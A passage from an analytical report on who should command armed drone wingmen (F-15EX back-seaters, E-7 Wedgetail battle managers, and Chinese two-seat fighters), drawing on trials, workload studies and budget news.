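Maj. Joshua Campbell, an F-15E weapon systems officer with 1,500 hours in the aircraft, made the fullest case from outside Boeing and the test squadrons. He had spent a year as a fellow at the Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. In TWZ's *USAF Should Look At China's Future Multi-Crew Fighter Model For F-15EX*, he argued that sensors will deliver more data than one person can process, even with AI sorting it. An enemy will use decoys and deception, and he doubted that software could draw sensible inferences in unfamiliar situations. Chinese planners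 also favor a second crew member for controlling drones. Campbell was arguing for his own profession, but he has done the back-seater's job in combat.

His main complaint was that the Air Force planned to leave the rear cockpit empty and use the F-15EX only for air-to-air missions. That complaint is already somewhat out of date. Newdick (2026), in *Operational F-15EXs Drop Live Bombs For The First Time*, reported that the first unit to receive the jet, the Oregon Air National Guard's 142nd Wing, was moving beyond air-to-air work. A broader mission makes the Air Force more likely to fill the seat, though TWZ's *Air-To-Ground Capabilities Are Already Creeping Into The F-15EX's Mission Set* mentions a second pilot or a mission specialist as alternatives to a weapon systems officer.

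### The F/A-18F's uncertain role

The Navy has used a Super Hornet to control drones, but the tests provide little evidence about control by back-seaters. NAVAIR's *US Navy Super Hornet teams with unmanned aerial vehicles in flight demos* describes four flights in California in 2022, in which a Block III Super Hornet, the newest version, commanded three drones. FlightGlobal reported that the pilot used a tablet to direct the drones through maneuvers. Boeing's *Advancing into the future* (2025) mentions Super Hornets controlling drones "with simple commands", which sounds like the coarse tasking that F-22 pilots have done.

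The Navy is still working on drones for its carriers but does not appear to have decided who will control them. Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, an F/A-18 pilot and weapons school instructor, said in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* that the service was "still figuring out" what its CCA would look like. In December 2025, the Navy demonstrated teaming between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026). When the Navy tried out tactics for controlling several CCA in a simulator, it used F-35 pilots, who fly alone.

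Australia has more reason to decide soon who should control the drones, because it has both the two-seat F/A-18F and the Ghost Bat. An Australian F/A-18F took part in the December 2025 trial in which a Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120. The back-seater is therefore a natural candidate for controller, but the trial did not establish that as a permanent role.

### What Apache crews have done

The closest precedent is the Apache, whose copilot-gunner sits in front of the pilot and does the work that a back-seater would do in a fighter. The U.S. Army divides the crew's control over a drone into levels. At level 2 the crew watches the drone's video, at level 3 it also controls the sensor, and at level 4 it can also steer the drone.

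Lt. Col. Pat Davis, who commanded the battalion that took the AH-64E, the newest Apache, on its first combat deployment, told Breaking Defense that drones had helped his crews in about 60 percent of their direct-fire missions in Afghanistan. The crews used the drones' video to see enemies before arriving, and took over a drone's sensors less often. They used level 4, where a crew can also launch the drone's weapons, only in training. Much of the teaming was improvised, and Davis said it "depended on who showed up." These details are more modest than an Army spokesman's statement in Army Times' *Army's multidomain battle brings manned-unmanned teaming to the fore* (2017) that crews had used this teaming "with great success in Iraq and Afghanistan".

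This deployment is decent evidence that a two-person crew can use a drone's sensors in combat, but it doesn't show that the second crew member can authorize a drone's weapons while the pilot fights.

The Army had earlier measured the workload in a simulator. Durbin and Hicks (2009), in *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment*, had ten Apache pilots fly escort missions in two-person crews, with one drone and two days of training. After each mission, the participants rated their workload on the 1-to-10 Bedford scale. Two experienced Apache pilots watched and gave their own ratings. The Army required a rating no higher than 6 and preferred one no higher than 5.

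| Who gave the rating | Gunner | Pilot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crew, missions with the drone | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Crew, estimate for similar missions without it | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Expert observers, missions with the drone | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The crews reported that the drone did not add to the gunner's workload overall. It was one more sensor to manage, but its view from above made targets easier to find and gave the crews more time. The observers judged the crews to be much busier. Their rating of 4.9 only just meets the Army's preferred limit and means the gunner couldn't give additional tasks the attention they needed. The observers' ratings are probably more reliable, since the observers could see the whole battle and notice mistakes that the crews missed.

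Durbin and Hicks also tracked the gunners' eyes. The gunners spent 49 percent of the time looking at the display with the drone's video and only 6 percent looking outside, while the pilots looked outside roughly 75 percent of the time. In the one comparison mission without the drone, the gunner looked outside 2 percent of the time, so the drone doesn't seem to have caused the gunners' low figure. The result supports the basic idea of a two-person crew, in which one person can watch screens because the other is looking outside.

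Gunners still missed radio calls and let the helicopter's own sight drift until it hit its stops. One asked for and received approval for level 4 control but stayed at level 3, believing he had level 4. Several times, crews flew near or over the enemy they were supposed to attack from a distance, or fired missiles outside the permitted limits. Durbin and Hicks put this down to limited training and poor display symbols. The observers nevertheless rated all ten missions successful.

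Progress on these problems was slow, although more training and better displays should have fixed many of them. In 2019 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that teaming Apaches with drones was still of limited effectiveness. Sharing video required exacting technical coordination before the mission, and the interfaces, procedures and concepts for using it were "not mature". An F-15EX crew would have a harder job than the Apache crews in the simulator, because its back-seater might have four jets to control, without the ground operator who could fly the Apache crews' one drone for them.

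### People, distance and risk

A shortage of two-seat fighters is a weak reason to prefer the F-22 for controlling CCA. In April 2026 the Air Force had about 25 F-15EXs and 216 F-15Es, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Doubles Planned F-15EX Fleet to 267 Fighters*. The planned F-15EX fleet had just grown from 129 to 267. By 2032, when the Air Force wants at least 500 CCA, deliveries of about two dozen jets a year would give it around 170 F-15EXs, nearly as many as its F-22s.

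A shortage of people is more serious. TWZ's *F-15EX Testers Are Now Preparing The Eagle II For Rapidly Adapting* explains that the F-15EX has to be effective with one pilot because Air National Guard units flew the F-15C that way. Those units would have to find and train back-seaters. Hunter (2025), in *Flight Ready*, describes a nine-month basic course for new F-15E pilots and weapon systems officers, which only begins their training on the jet. Squadrons also need more crews than aircraft, and the back-seaters' salaries continue as long as the seat is in use.

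Supporters reply that the seat already exists. Giving an F-22 or F-35 a second cockpit would mean redesigning the aircraft, while the Air Force has paid for one in every F-15EX. The seat still has to be staffed, and a better reply is that many of the additional F-15EXs will replace F-15Es, whose squadrons already have weapon systems officers. In August 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wrote that Seymour Johnson Air Force Base in North Carolina was due to receive the F-15EXs in the 2027 budget, if Congress funds them. *Senator Budd Secures F-15EX Aircraft for Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*, from Senator Ted Budd's office, reproduces the letter, which also promises to keep the base's F-15 training unit. Campbell had suggested using qualified F-15E instructors to train the new kind of back-seater, and many of those instructors would be at this base. Meink did not say whether the new jets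 would fly with two people.

The F-15EX's lack of stealth is harder to answer. It keeps the aircraft out of the heavily defended airspace that the Air Force reserves for the F-35A and F-47, as Air Force Times' *US Air Force aims to double F-15EX Eagle fleet* reports. The back-seater may therefore have to control drones from farther away. That distance makes jamming easier and an order to cancel less certain to get through, but it also gives the crew more time to think. Campbell proposed that an F-15EX could take command of drones between their bases and the front, then pass them to fighters farther forward. This would use the aircraft's range well, but if the forward fighter is an F-22, the hardest decisions go back to a lone pilot.

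A two-person crew also has to coordinate. By one informal estimate, Apache crews spent nearly a third of their time on communication and coordination. In the simulator study, 80 percent of the pilots said missions with the drone required more coordination than missions without it, while the gunners were split. Some participants said they needed to talk less because both could see the same picture, and one credited a good briefing beforehand. These comments support giving the pilot a simple view of what the drones are doing and agreeing on short phrases before takeoff. The findings also suggest that a prompt with a ten-second limit would not suit a crew that is supposed to discuss doubtful contacts.

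Finally, an enemy who shoots down a two-seat fighter may kill or capture two people instead of one. The rear seat already exists, but filling it puts another person at risk. The number of people in the whole formation matters more than the number in each aircraft. An F-15EX with a full crew and four drones puts two people in danger, compared with five in a formation of five single-seat fighters. But an F-22 with four drones risks only one, so the second crew member has to improve decisions or the crew's chances of survival enough to justify the added risk.

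### How a two-person crew would fail

Unclear roles might go unnoticed until the crew has to shoot. If the pilot says "take him" about a distant contact, the back-seater could hear an order to authorize a wingman's missile when the pilot only meant "track him". Or each may assume that the other has checked the identification, so neither makes the decision even though both have looked at the display. Commanders can check for this before takeoff by asking the pilot and the back-seater separately who may authorize a shot and what happens if they disagree. A sensible rule would let one named person authorize a shot and either crew member cancel it. The log should record which cockpit gave the command.

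A back-seater who is absorbed in the drones leaves different signs, many of them seen in the Apache simulator. Radio calls go unanswered, nobody manages the fighter's own sensors, and warnings reach the pilot late. The pilot may also get drawn in. Some Apache pilots looked at the drone's video to help the gunner find targets, so they weren't watching outside the aircraft either. This could be especially dangerous in an F-15EX. *U.S. Air Force Looks To Finally Add Missile Warning System* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that the jet entered service without a missile warning system and that the Air Force was still looking for one in October. The jet has other electronic defenses, but a heat-seeking missile gives off no radar signal for them to detect. Instructors could test crews by staging an attack on the fighter just as a wingman requests permission to shoot, and timing how long the back-seater takes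 to notice.

Even an attentive back-seater can't always keep working while the pilot dodges a missile, because both are in the same aircraft. In a 6 g turn, the back-seater's arm weighs six times as much as usual, and a touch screen becomes very hard to use. The Apache pilots gave evasive maneuvers a workload rating of 5, their highest for any task, and one participant wrote that they were too demanding to combine with using the drone. A crew could agree to treat any request from a wingman during such a maneuver as refused until the back-seater can look at it properly. They would lose some shots that way, probably including a few at the aircraft attacking them.

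## Control by airborne battle managers aboard the E-7 Wedgetail

A battle manager aboard an E-7 Wedgetail can study a wingman's request while two pilots fly the aircraft, which is usually far from the nearest enemy fighter. Boeing builds the E-7 from its 737 airliner and mounts a large radar on top. The Australian version, the E-7A, has ten consoles for the mission crew, according to the defense journalist Smart. The crew combines the radar's tracks with information from other sources, passes the results to aircraft, ships and ground forces, and directs fighters and tankers.

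During Exercise Pitch Black in August 2026, an E-7A crew helped coordinate aircraft from several nations so that they could operate safely together (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). The crew worked with a Japanese E-2D Hawkeye, a smaller radar aircraft, and an Australian control unit on the ground. Battle managers therefore already handle tasking and flight safety for many crewed aircraft at once. Adding a few drones is a smaller step for them than for a fighter pilot, at least until a drone has a target to engage.

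### Advising, directing and authorizing

A battle manager who tells a fighter pilot about two contacts 80 kilometers to the north is giving advice, and the pilot decides what to do with it. Sending the pilot to intercept the contacts is direction, which the pilot follows, but an order to intercept doesn't by itself include permission to shoot. Giving that permission is authorization, and a battle manager can do it only if a commander has delegated the power. In some operations a more senior officer on the ground keeps that power, and the battle manager relays that officer's decision.

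American crews use separate radio code words for these steps. A "bandit" is an aircraft identified as an enemy, but the word does not authorize anyone to fire. "Hostile" means an enemy that crews may fire on under the rules of engagement. A battle manager who confuses the two has made a serious mistake.

When a drone carries the missile, the battle manager's authorization becomes the last human decision before launch. This changes the job more than it may seem, because battle managers are used to authorizing someone who will reconsider the shot before firing.

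### The June 2025 trial

On June 16, 2025, Boeing announced that a single operator aboard an Australian E-7A had controlled two MQ-28 Ghost Bats in flight and a third that was simulated. The operator had the drones fly ahead of the E-7A to protect it and carry out a mission against an airborne target. *RAAF MQ-28A Ghost Bat Teams Up with E-7A Wedgetail AEW&C Aircraft* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that the target was also simulated. The trial took place at the Woomera range in South Australia, according to Kadidal's *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target*.

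The operator's title was Mission Execution Custodian, according to EX2's *USAF demonstrates MUM-T with F-15 and F-16 and Kratos XQ-58A*. Glen Ferguson, who runs Boeing's MQ-28 program, had earlier explained how an operator takes on such a role. A launch and recovery operator oversees the takeoff, then hands the drone to a crewed aircraft, whose crew gives it tasks. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test* quotes this explanation and reports that Ferguson named the F-35A and F/A-18F as possible recipients, as well as the E-7A. So Boeing designed the Ghost Bat to be handed over to several types of crewed aircraft, including the E-7A.

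Ferguson also called the trial a first step toward integrating partners' software and communications "natively" into the E-7A. This suggests that the operator used equipment added for the trial and that an ordinary E-7A crew could not have done the same from its standard consoles.

The trial is good evidence that one person on a radar aircraft can control two real jets at once, but weaker evidence that a battle manager can handle more drones than a pilot can. EX2 reported that the U.S. Air Force had just flown a similar test in Florida, in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones. An operator with no aircraft to fly ought to be able to control more than two, but the Australians had only two Ghost Bats in the air.

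### The missile shot of December 2025

On December 8, 2025, the Australians used the same arrangement to fire a real missile at a real aircraft. The shot was part of Trial Kareela 25-4, again at Woomera. Two accounts describe who did what. One is a press release from Boeing (2025), and the other comes from Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the head of the Australian air force, whom Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* quotes. Together they give this sequence:

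1. The Ghost Bat, the E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet took off from separate locations. The Ghost Bat carried a single AIM-120.
2. Once the Ghost Bat was airborne, an operator aboard the E-7A took custodianship of it, which made that person responsible for its safety and for overseeing the engagement.
3. The F/A-18F joined the Ghost Bat in combat formation and provided sensor coverage.
4. The F/A-18F identified and tracked the target, an Australian-made Phoenix jet drone. All three aircraft then shared the targeting data. Chappell described this step as a handoff of the designated target to the E-7A.
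5. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position.
6. The custodian aboard the E-7A authorized the Ghost Bat to attack.
7. The Ghost Bat launched the missile, which destroyed the target.

If Boeing listed steps 5 and 6 in the order they happened, the Ghost Bat was already in position, or nearly so, when the authorization arrived. The information behind the decision therefore had little time to become outdated. A custodian who authorized the attack while the drone was still flying into range would have been approving it several minutes before the drone could carry it out.

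Neither Boeing nor the Australian military disclosed whether the Ghost Bat could have found the target by itself. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* noted that photographs of the trial didn't show the infrared sensor that some Ghost Bats carry in the nose, and suggested that the E-7A or the F/A-18F might have supplied the target data. Boeing says the F/A-18F identified and tracked the target.

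### One crew identified the target and another authorized the shot

The F/A-18F crew identified the target, and the custodian, aboard another aircraft, relied on that identification to authorize the attack. This division is the most important feature of the trial for anyone assigning control, because a lone F-22 pilot would usually hold both powers.

The split is attractive because the fighter crew and the custodian each did the part that suited their position. The Super Hornet was near the Ghost Bat and had its sensors on the target, while the custodian had time and a wider view. An attack also needed both, since the custodian had no target until the fighter crew supplied one, and the fighter crew could not fire the drone's missile.

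However, each could have relied on the other. A fighter crew may be less careful with a label if somebody else will make the decision, and a custodian may assume that the crew must be right because it is so much closer. The custodian could have checked the identification against the E-7A's own radar, but neither Boeing nor Chappell mentioned such a check. Without one, the custodian was passing on somebody else's judgment, which fails the first of the five tests of a deliberate authorization.

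The trial could not have exposed this problem, because everyone involved knew that the target was a Phoenix drone on a test range and nobody had to decide whether to believe an identification that might be wrong. The trial did prove that a command from an E-7A can reach a Ghost Bat and result in a kill. Wing Commander Phillip Parsons, a detachment commander in the unit that experiments with the drones, told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that the team had gone from idea to missile shot in nine months.

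Australia doesn't seem to have settled on the E-7A as the usual controller either. The Department of Defence described the Ghost Bat as a wingman to the E-7A, with the F/A-18F in support. But Pat Conroy, the minister for defense industry, said at the time that the Ghost Bat "turns a single fighter into a combat team", and wanted at least three drones for every crewed combat aircraft.

### What was autonomous about the shot

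Boeing called the shot an "autonomous weapon engagement", but Chappell said the E-7A's custodian "provided the command authorities" for the Ghost Bat to deploy, engage and fire.

Boeing's list of events is consistent with Chappell's account, since it includes the authorization from the E-7A. The company presumably used "autonomous" to describe how the drone flew, moved into position and carried out the launch once it had permission. In both accounts, humans selected the one target and approved the attack, so the Ghost Bat acted as a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions.

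A reader who saw only the headline phrase could easily conclude that the drone had chosen to fire. Chappell's account establishes that a human gave the command in this trial, but it does not establish that the software needs a human. Whichever adjective the manufacturer uses, anyone judging a future demonstration should ask who selected the target and what the drone would have done if no human had responded.

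### The case for a battle manager

The custodian's main advantage over a pilot is having more attention to spare. Operators at an E-7A console don't have to dodge missiles or avoid hitting the ground, and their seats move far less than a fighter pilot's. The custodian can think about a doubtful contact for a full minute if the battle allows it. The drones' requests will still come in clusters when enemy formations arrive, but they will coincide with the custodian's own fight for survival far less often than they would with a pilot's.

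The E-7A's radar also covers far more of the sky than a fighter's, partly because of its height. From 10,000 meters, the horizon at sea level is about 410 kilometers away, compared with about 23 kilometers for a radar on a 30-meter mast on the ground. Actual detection range depends on the target and the radar, but no radar of this kind can detect anything past the horizon. Airborne radars once lost low-flying aircraft against the ground behind them. Suorsa explains in *The Role of Airborne Early Warning & Control Platforms* that modern ones pick these aircraft out by their motion.

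Defence Connect's *E-7A Wedgetail Airborne Early Warning & Control Aircraft* says an E-7A can cover more than 4 million square kilometers in a mission, or about half of Australia. This coverage helps with identification because a custodian can often see where a contact took off, which route it followed and who else is nearby. A fighter pilot who detects the same aircraft nose-on at 100 kilometers has none of that history unless somebody sends it.

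The Australian Department of Defence lists a new friend-or-foe interrogator among the E-7A Wedgetail upgrades in part of its AIR5077 project, along with encryption, communications and navigation equipment. *Australia completes E-7A Wedgetail upgrades under Project AIR5077* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the project reached final operational capability in November 2026. An interrogator can confirm that an aircraft is friendly if the aircraft answers correctly. It can't confirm that an aircraft is an enemy, because friendly aircraft with broken transponders and airliners without the military equipment don't answer either.

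The battle manager controlling the drones can consult colleagues on board. One person might watch the drones while another calls the fighter that identified a possible target and a third checks civilian flight plans. When one operator is busy, a supervisor can move a drone to another operator's console. Having a crew doesn't guarantee a good decision. In 1994, U.S. fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters while an American radar aircraft was on duty.

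Finally, battle managers already spend much of their time applying rules of engagement. They keep track of the day's airspace restrictions, the friendly flights and the standards for calling a contact hostile. A fighter pilot also knows these rules but has to recall them during a fight, while the battle manager can have them open on the console. This experience could be even more useful for release parameters than for single shots, because defining a block of airspace and working out who might enter it before it expires resembles battle managers' existing work.

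### Distance and secondhand information

The battle manager aboard an E-7 stays safe by keeping far from the fighting, but that distance weakens the radio link to the drone. The E-7 has larger antennas and more electrical power than a fighter, which make up for only part of the loss. A fighter near the drone could relay the commands, but the battle manager would then depend on two links, and an order to cancel would not reach the drone if either one failed.

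A weak data link is less of a problem for tasking than for weapon authorization. A wingman on patrol can keep patrolling without contact, but one that needs approval for each shot can't fire once the enemy jams the link. Commanders would therefore be tempted to have the custodian set release parameters before the fight, while the link still works. The custodian has extra time to set them well, but loses much of the benefit of the wide radar picture if they can't act on what it shows later.

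At missile range, a fighter crew sees the target only as a symbol, much as a battle manager does. This weakens the objection some critics would raise, that nobody should authorize a killing from a console when they can see the target only as data. But the fighter crew also has an independent radar close to the target and a feel for how the fight is going, such as whether the other aircraft is maneuvering like an attacker. In December, the Australians gave the E-7A the benefit of a closer radar by sending a Super Hornet along, but a feel for the fight is harder to send over a data link.

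### A large target in a small fleet

An E-7 is as big as an airliner, can't maneuver like a fighter and gives away its position whenever its radar transmits. In *Eyes Above the Battlespace*, a history of radar aircraft, Renwick (2026) argues that recent wars have confirmed the importance of these aircraft while exposing their vulnerability to long-range weapons. The E-7 becomes an even better target if an enemy knows that it also approves the drones' shots.

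Iran attacked Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia with missiles and drones and destroyed a U.S. Air Force E-3 Sentry on the ground. The E-3 is the older radar aircraft that the E-7 would replace. Suorsa dates the attack to March 27, 2026, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Asking for $1.5B to Fund E-7 in 2027* places the loss in April. The Air Force had six E-3s at the base and has 15 left in total.

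Few countries could absorb many such losses. Australia has six E-7As. Britain is getting three, the second of which Boeing rolled out in August (Jennings, 2026). As a rule of thumb, an air force needs three or four large aircraft to keep one on station around the clock, because the others are in maintenance or flying to and from the battle. So Australia could keep one or perhaps two E-7As on station continuously, and Britain would struggle to keep one.

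Australia's E-7As may also retire before the drones. Forrester reports in *Details emerge on Australian Wedgetail replacement* that the country intends to start studying a successor in 2029 and to replace the aircraft from the mid-2030s. A custodian's post should therefore not depend too heavily on one type of aircraft.

### The American purchase in December 2026

The U.S. Air Force has seven E-7s under contract and none in service. It chose the E-7 in 2023 and planned to buy 26. In June 2025, the Pentagon tried to cancel the program because of delays, rising costs and doubts that the aircraft would survive against advanced anti-aircraft weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Kill E-7 Wedgetail Buy* reported. The Pentagon wanted to buy more E-2D Hawkeyes instead and later rely on satellites to track aircraft.

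Congress refused to cancel the E-7 program and added $1.1 billion to continue it. On April 30, 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told lawmakers that the service had contracts for five development aircraft in addition to the two prototypes already on order. Air & Space Forces Magazine's report on the hearing, *Meink*, noted that the Air Force had nevertheless requested no E-7 money for fiscal 2027.

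Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed that decision two weeks later. The White House then asked for about $1.55 billion, including $651 million from the Navy's Hawkeye budget. House appropriators supported the full amount for the E-7 but restored the Navy's money, according to Defense One's *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail* (2026). They also ordered Meink to explain how many E-7s the Air Force needs and when it will build them. Air Force Times' *House backs $1.55 billion to revive E-7 Wedgetail, spares Navy Hawkeye* noted that the money would pay for prototypes and development, not a fleet.

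As of early December 2026, Congress still hasn't passed a full defense budget for the fiscal year that began in October. Hadley (2026) reported in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* that a stopgap law freezes Pentagon spending levels through December 11. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), dated November 15, was a working draft for the committee. The E-7 program will probably survive because it has supporters in the White House, the Pentagon and Congress, but its eventual size is uncertain. Air & Space Forces Magazine judged in May that it could be well short of 26 aircraft.

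Boeing is due to deliver the two prototypes in 2028, and FlightGlobal reported that a decision on full production would follow. Singsit (2026) reported in *US Air Force launches market research for E-7 Wedgetail flight trainers* that the Air Force was still looking for companies to build E-7 training devices in August 2026. When the first CCA enter service, the Air Force might have a couple of E-7s, which will be busy with testing. An American commander who wants battle managers to control the first drones will have to put the managers somewhere else or borrow an ally's aircraft.

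### Escorts, smaller aircraft and the ground

The wingmen could make the E-7 less vulnerable by escorting it. The Australian air force has had this role in mind since the start of the Ghost Bat program, and the operator in the June 2025 trial practiced it. The escorts stay fairly close to the E-7, so the link is shorter and harder to jam. An attacker is also easier to identify when it is flying straight at a radar aircraft that has been tracking it for ten minutes. Escort is probably the most suitable job for armed drones controlled by a battle manager.

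Ghost Bats can protect the E-7A only if they fly far enough ahead of it. If they patrol 100 kilometers ahead, an enemy with a 300-kilometer-range missile can fire at the E-7A from 200 kilometers beyond them, out of reach of their AIM-120s. Sending them farther ahead solves this but lengthens the control link. Airborne escorts also would not have saved the E-3 that Iran destroyed at its base.

Another answer is to spread battle managers over more aircraft. Renwick expects airborne radar to move from a few large aircraft to distributed and possibly uncrewed systems. D'Urso (2026) reports in *NATO Selects Saab GlobalEye to Replace E-3 AWACS Fleet* that NATO allies decided in July 2026 to buy up to ten Saab GlobalEyes, which use a business-jet airframe smaller than the E-7's. The U.S. Navy has even more Hawkeyes. Suorsa counts at least 15 aboard the three carriers that took part in the war with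 Iran.

Smaller aircraft have fewer consoles, so each can control fewer drones, and a battle manager aboard has fewer colleagues to consult. Meink acknowledged that the Hawkeye is "not in the same class" as the E-7. Spreading control across several aircraft is still worthwhile if losing one would otherwise leave every drone without a controller. It creates more occasions for a handover, though commanders might change the controller to suit the mission anyway.

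The battle manager need not be on the radar aircraft. Renwick describes a 1944 U.S. Navy project that put radars on aircraft but left control to people on ships and on the ground. Satellites could again separate the radar from the controllers. Defense One's *Air Force Secretary doubles down on space-based radar bet* reported in April 2026 that the Air Force had awarded a base contract for a space-based system to detect airborne threats. Satellites can replace the E-7's radar, but somebody still has to decide on each shot. A battle manager in a bunker would be safer than one in an E-7 and would have a roomful of colleagues, but would depend completely on long-distance communications links. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, prefers the E-7 because it can put the battle manager "in the right space, at the right time".

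### How control from an E-7 would fail

Stale tracks are hard to notice because they look like current ones. When a radar temporarily loses a contact, the software usually keeps the symbol moving along its last known course. An aircraft flying at 270 meters per second can be 4 kilometers from its last measured position after 15 seconds, and if it has turned, the symbol is moving in the wrong direction. Every relay between the fighter that found the target and the custodian can add delay. Two aircraft that cross paths may also swap labels, so that a friendly fighter is marked "hostile".

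A good display would show the age of the last real measurement and which aircraft supplied it. The log should record both at the moment of authorization. Instructors can test whether custodians notice this information by freezing the updates on one contact during an exercise, letting its symbol keep moving, and seeing who approves the shot.

Controlling the drones of a formation of eight fighters could occupy most of the E-7A's ten consoles. Conroy's goal of three drones per fighter would give the formation 24 drones. In the June trial, one operator controlled three drones, one of them simulated. At that ratio, the formation's drones would occupy eight consoles and leave two for the rest of the battle. At two drones per operator, they would need twelve consoles, more than the E-7A has. Better autonomy will let each operator task more drones, but it won't shorten the time needed to judge contacts.

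The first sign of saturation would be a lengthening queue. If six requests reach one custodian at once and each takes 20 seconds, the last waits 100 seconds before anybody looks at it. An aircraft at the same speed covers 27 kilometers in that time. The custodian may respond by approving requests faster, which would appear in the log as shorter response times as the queue grows. A supervisor who notices this can move drones to another console or tell some of them to hold fire. It's a bad sign if the supervisor has also taken over a console, because then nobody is watching the queue.

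The worst failure is losing the E-7 itself, because the formation could lose the controller of all its drones and most of its radar picture at once, whereas losing a fighter removes the controller of only a few drones. Even an undamaged E-7 may lose control of its drones if it turns away from a threat, as it should, and flies out of range of them.

If the E-7 drops off the network, nearby fighter pilots may each assume that they now have authority over the drones, or that somebody else does. Unless the orders name a successor, the drones should hold fire and fly home, even though the formation loses their missiles when it most needs them. An attack that the battle manager approved just before the loss is more dangerous, because the drone may complete it with nobody left to call it off. A short expiry time on every authorization limits that risk. Commanders can rehearse the transfer of authority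 by taking the E-7 off the network without warning during an exercise and asking each crew separately who may now authorize the drones to fire.

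## China's two-seat J-20S and Russia's Su-57 with the S-70 Okhotnik

China and Russia have each built a two-seat version of a stealth fighter, and officials or experts in both countries expect the second crew member to command drones. No American stealth fighter has a second seat. The public evidence from China and Russia consists mostly of statements about the future. It would strengthen Campbell's case for filling the back seat of the F-15EX if it showed that Chinese and Russian planners had tried both crew sizes and found that a lone pilot couldn't cope.

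### The planned job of the J-20S back-seater

The J-20S is the two-seat version of the J-20, China's most advanced fighter in service. Its manufacturer, state-owned AVIC, exhibited a scale model at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. *China debuts scale model of J-20S* (2024), in the state-run Global Times, reports that AVIC listed fighting alongside uncrewed aircraft as one of several abilities, along with electronic jamming, tactical command and precision strikes. Zhang Xuefeng, a military expert the paper interviewed, was more tentative, saying the J-20S "has potential" as a command aircraft, with some drones acting as extra sensors for the fighter and others launching weapons.

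Fu Qianshao, an aircraft researcher who spent decades in the Chinese air force, described the back-seater's job more fully in *Sky's no limit*, an article in the state-run China Daily (Zhao, 2025). Fu expects the back-seater to run the jamming equipment or coordinate the attacks of the fighter and its drones, because a single pilot would be too busy to do all this in combat. The rear cockpit could also have backup flight controls in case the pilot is wounded. Under this description, a back-seater might spend a whole mission jamming radars without tasking a drone.

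Chinese planners also want AI to help the back-seater process information and control several drones in real time, according to *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (Aita, 2025), a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. In this concept, the drones would fly ahead into the most dangerous airspace while the fighter stayed far behind.

Such help could make tasking much easier, but it could leave the back-seater with less information when deciding whether to fire. The developer of the FH-97A, a Chinese drone wingman, told Global Times that its drones would filter and combine what they detect. If software in the fighter then filters that data again, the back-seater may see only a label.

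Aita based this account on Chinese media and the September 2025 military parade in Beijing, and concluded that control of drones from crewed aircraft "is becoming a reality". The parade is weak support for that conclusion, because a J-20S flew overhead while a new stealth drone that closely resembles the American YFQ-42A went past on a truck.

### What J-16 back-seaters already do

China has much more experience with the J-16, a two-seat fighter without stealth, and had more than 245 of them by 2024. The J-16's back-seater has traditionally run the weapons, as in an F-15E. In January 2024, the state-owned Hong Kong newspaper Ta Kung Pao described the role as growing from "weapon controller" into "air mission commanding officer". Campbell, summarizing the article for TWZ, says the added duties include passing on intelligence from many sources, directing other aircraft, coordinating with ships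 and ground units, and commanding several drones.

Much of that is an airborne battle manager's work, and the J-16 has one person to do it, while an E-7A has ten consoles. A second crew member reduces the pilot's workload, but a back-seater with this many duties may have no more time than an F-22 pilot to assess a doubtful contact.

It's also uncertain how much of this J-16 crews can do today. Chinese state television has broadcast footage that supposedly shows J-16s commanding propeller-driven GJ-2 drones in swarm attacks during joint exercises. Analysts doubted that the air force could really do what the coverage showed, and Campbell acknowledged that such training may be scripted or that the new role may still be an aspiration. He expects the J-16 to serve as a testbed for the J-20S, which would fly ahead and command the J-16s behind it.

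The clearest Chinese argument for a second seat comes from Wang Danjing and Liu Ying of the Air Force Command College in Beijing. In a study from around 2021, they recommended pairing a two-seat fighter, which would control the drones, with a single-seat fighter, which would stand guard and attack. The two-seater should then have to dodge missiles less often, so its back-seater would lose less time to hard turns.

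Wang and Liu based their advice on workload. They cited American research showing that people's performance doesn't change in proportion to their workload, so giving pilots drones to control could harm their other work. Their study shows that Chinese officers share this American worry. By Campbell's account, they reasoned from that research and did not compare crews in flight.

### The GJ-11 film and the Wuhu trial

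In November 2025 the Chinese air force released a film of a GJ-11, a stealth attack drone, flying just ahead of a J-20 and a J-16D, the jamming version of the J-16. According to Wei's *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone working with crewed J-20*, this was the first time China had publicly shown crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together. In the film, the J-20 pilot says over the radio that he is "already collaborating with Xuanlong", the drone's code name.

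A pilot might say that whether he was tasking the drone or flying beside it while somebody on the ground gave it orders. Wang Ya'nan, who edits a Chinese aerospace magazine, thought the footage probably came from an air drill and showed some maturity, according to EurAsian Times. Chen's Aviation Week report, *China Shows Off GJ-11 Flying With Crewed Fighters, Teases New Platform*, was more cautious, describing growing integration or "potential teaming capability". That caution is justified, as it was with the photographs of an F-15EX beside a Ghost Bat. In 2022, state television had already shown an animation of a two-seat J-20 directing a formation of stealth drones.

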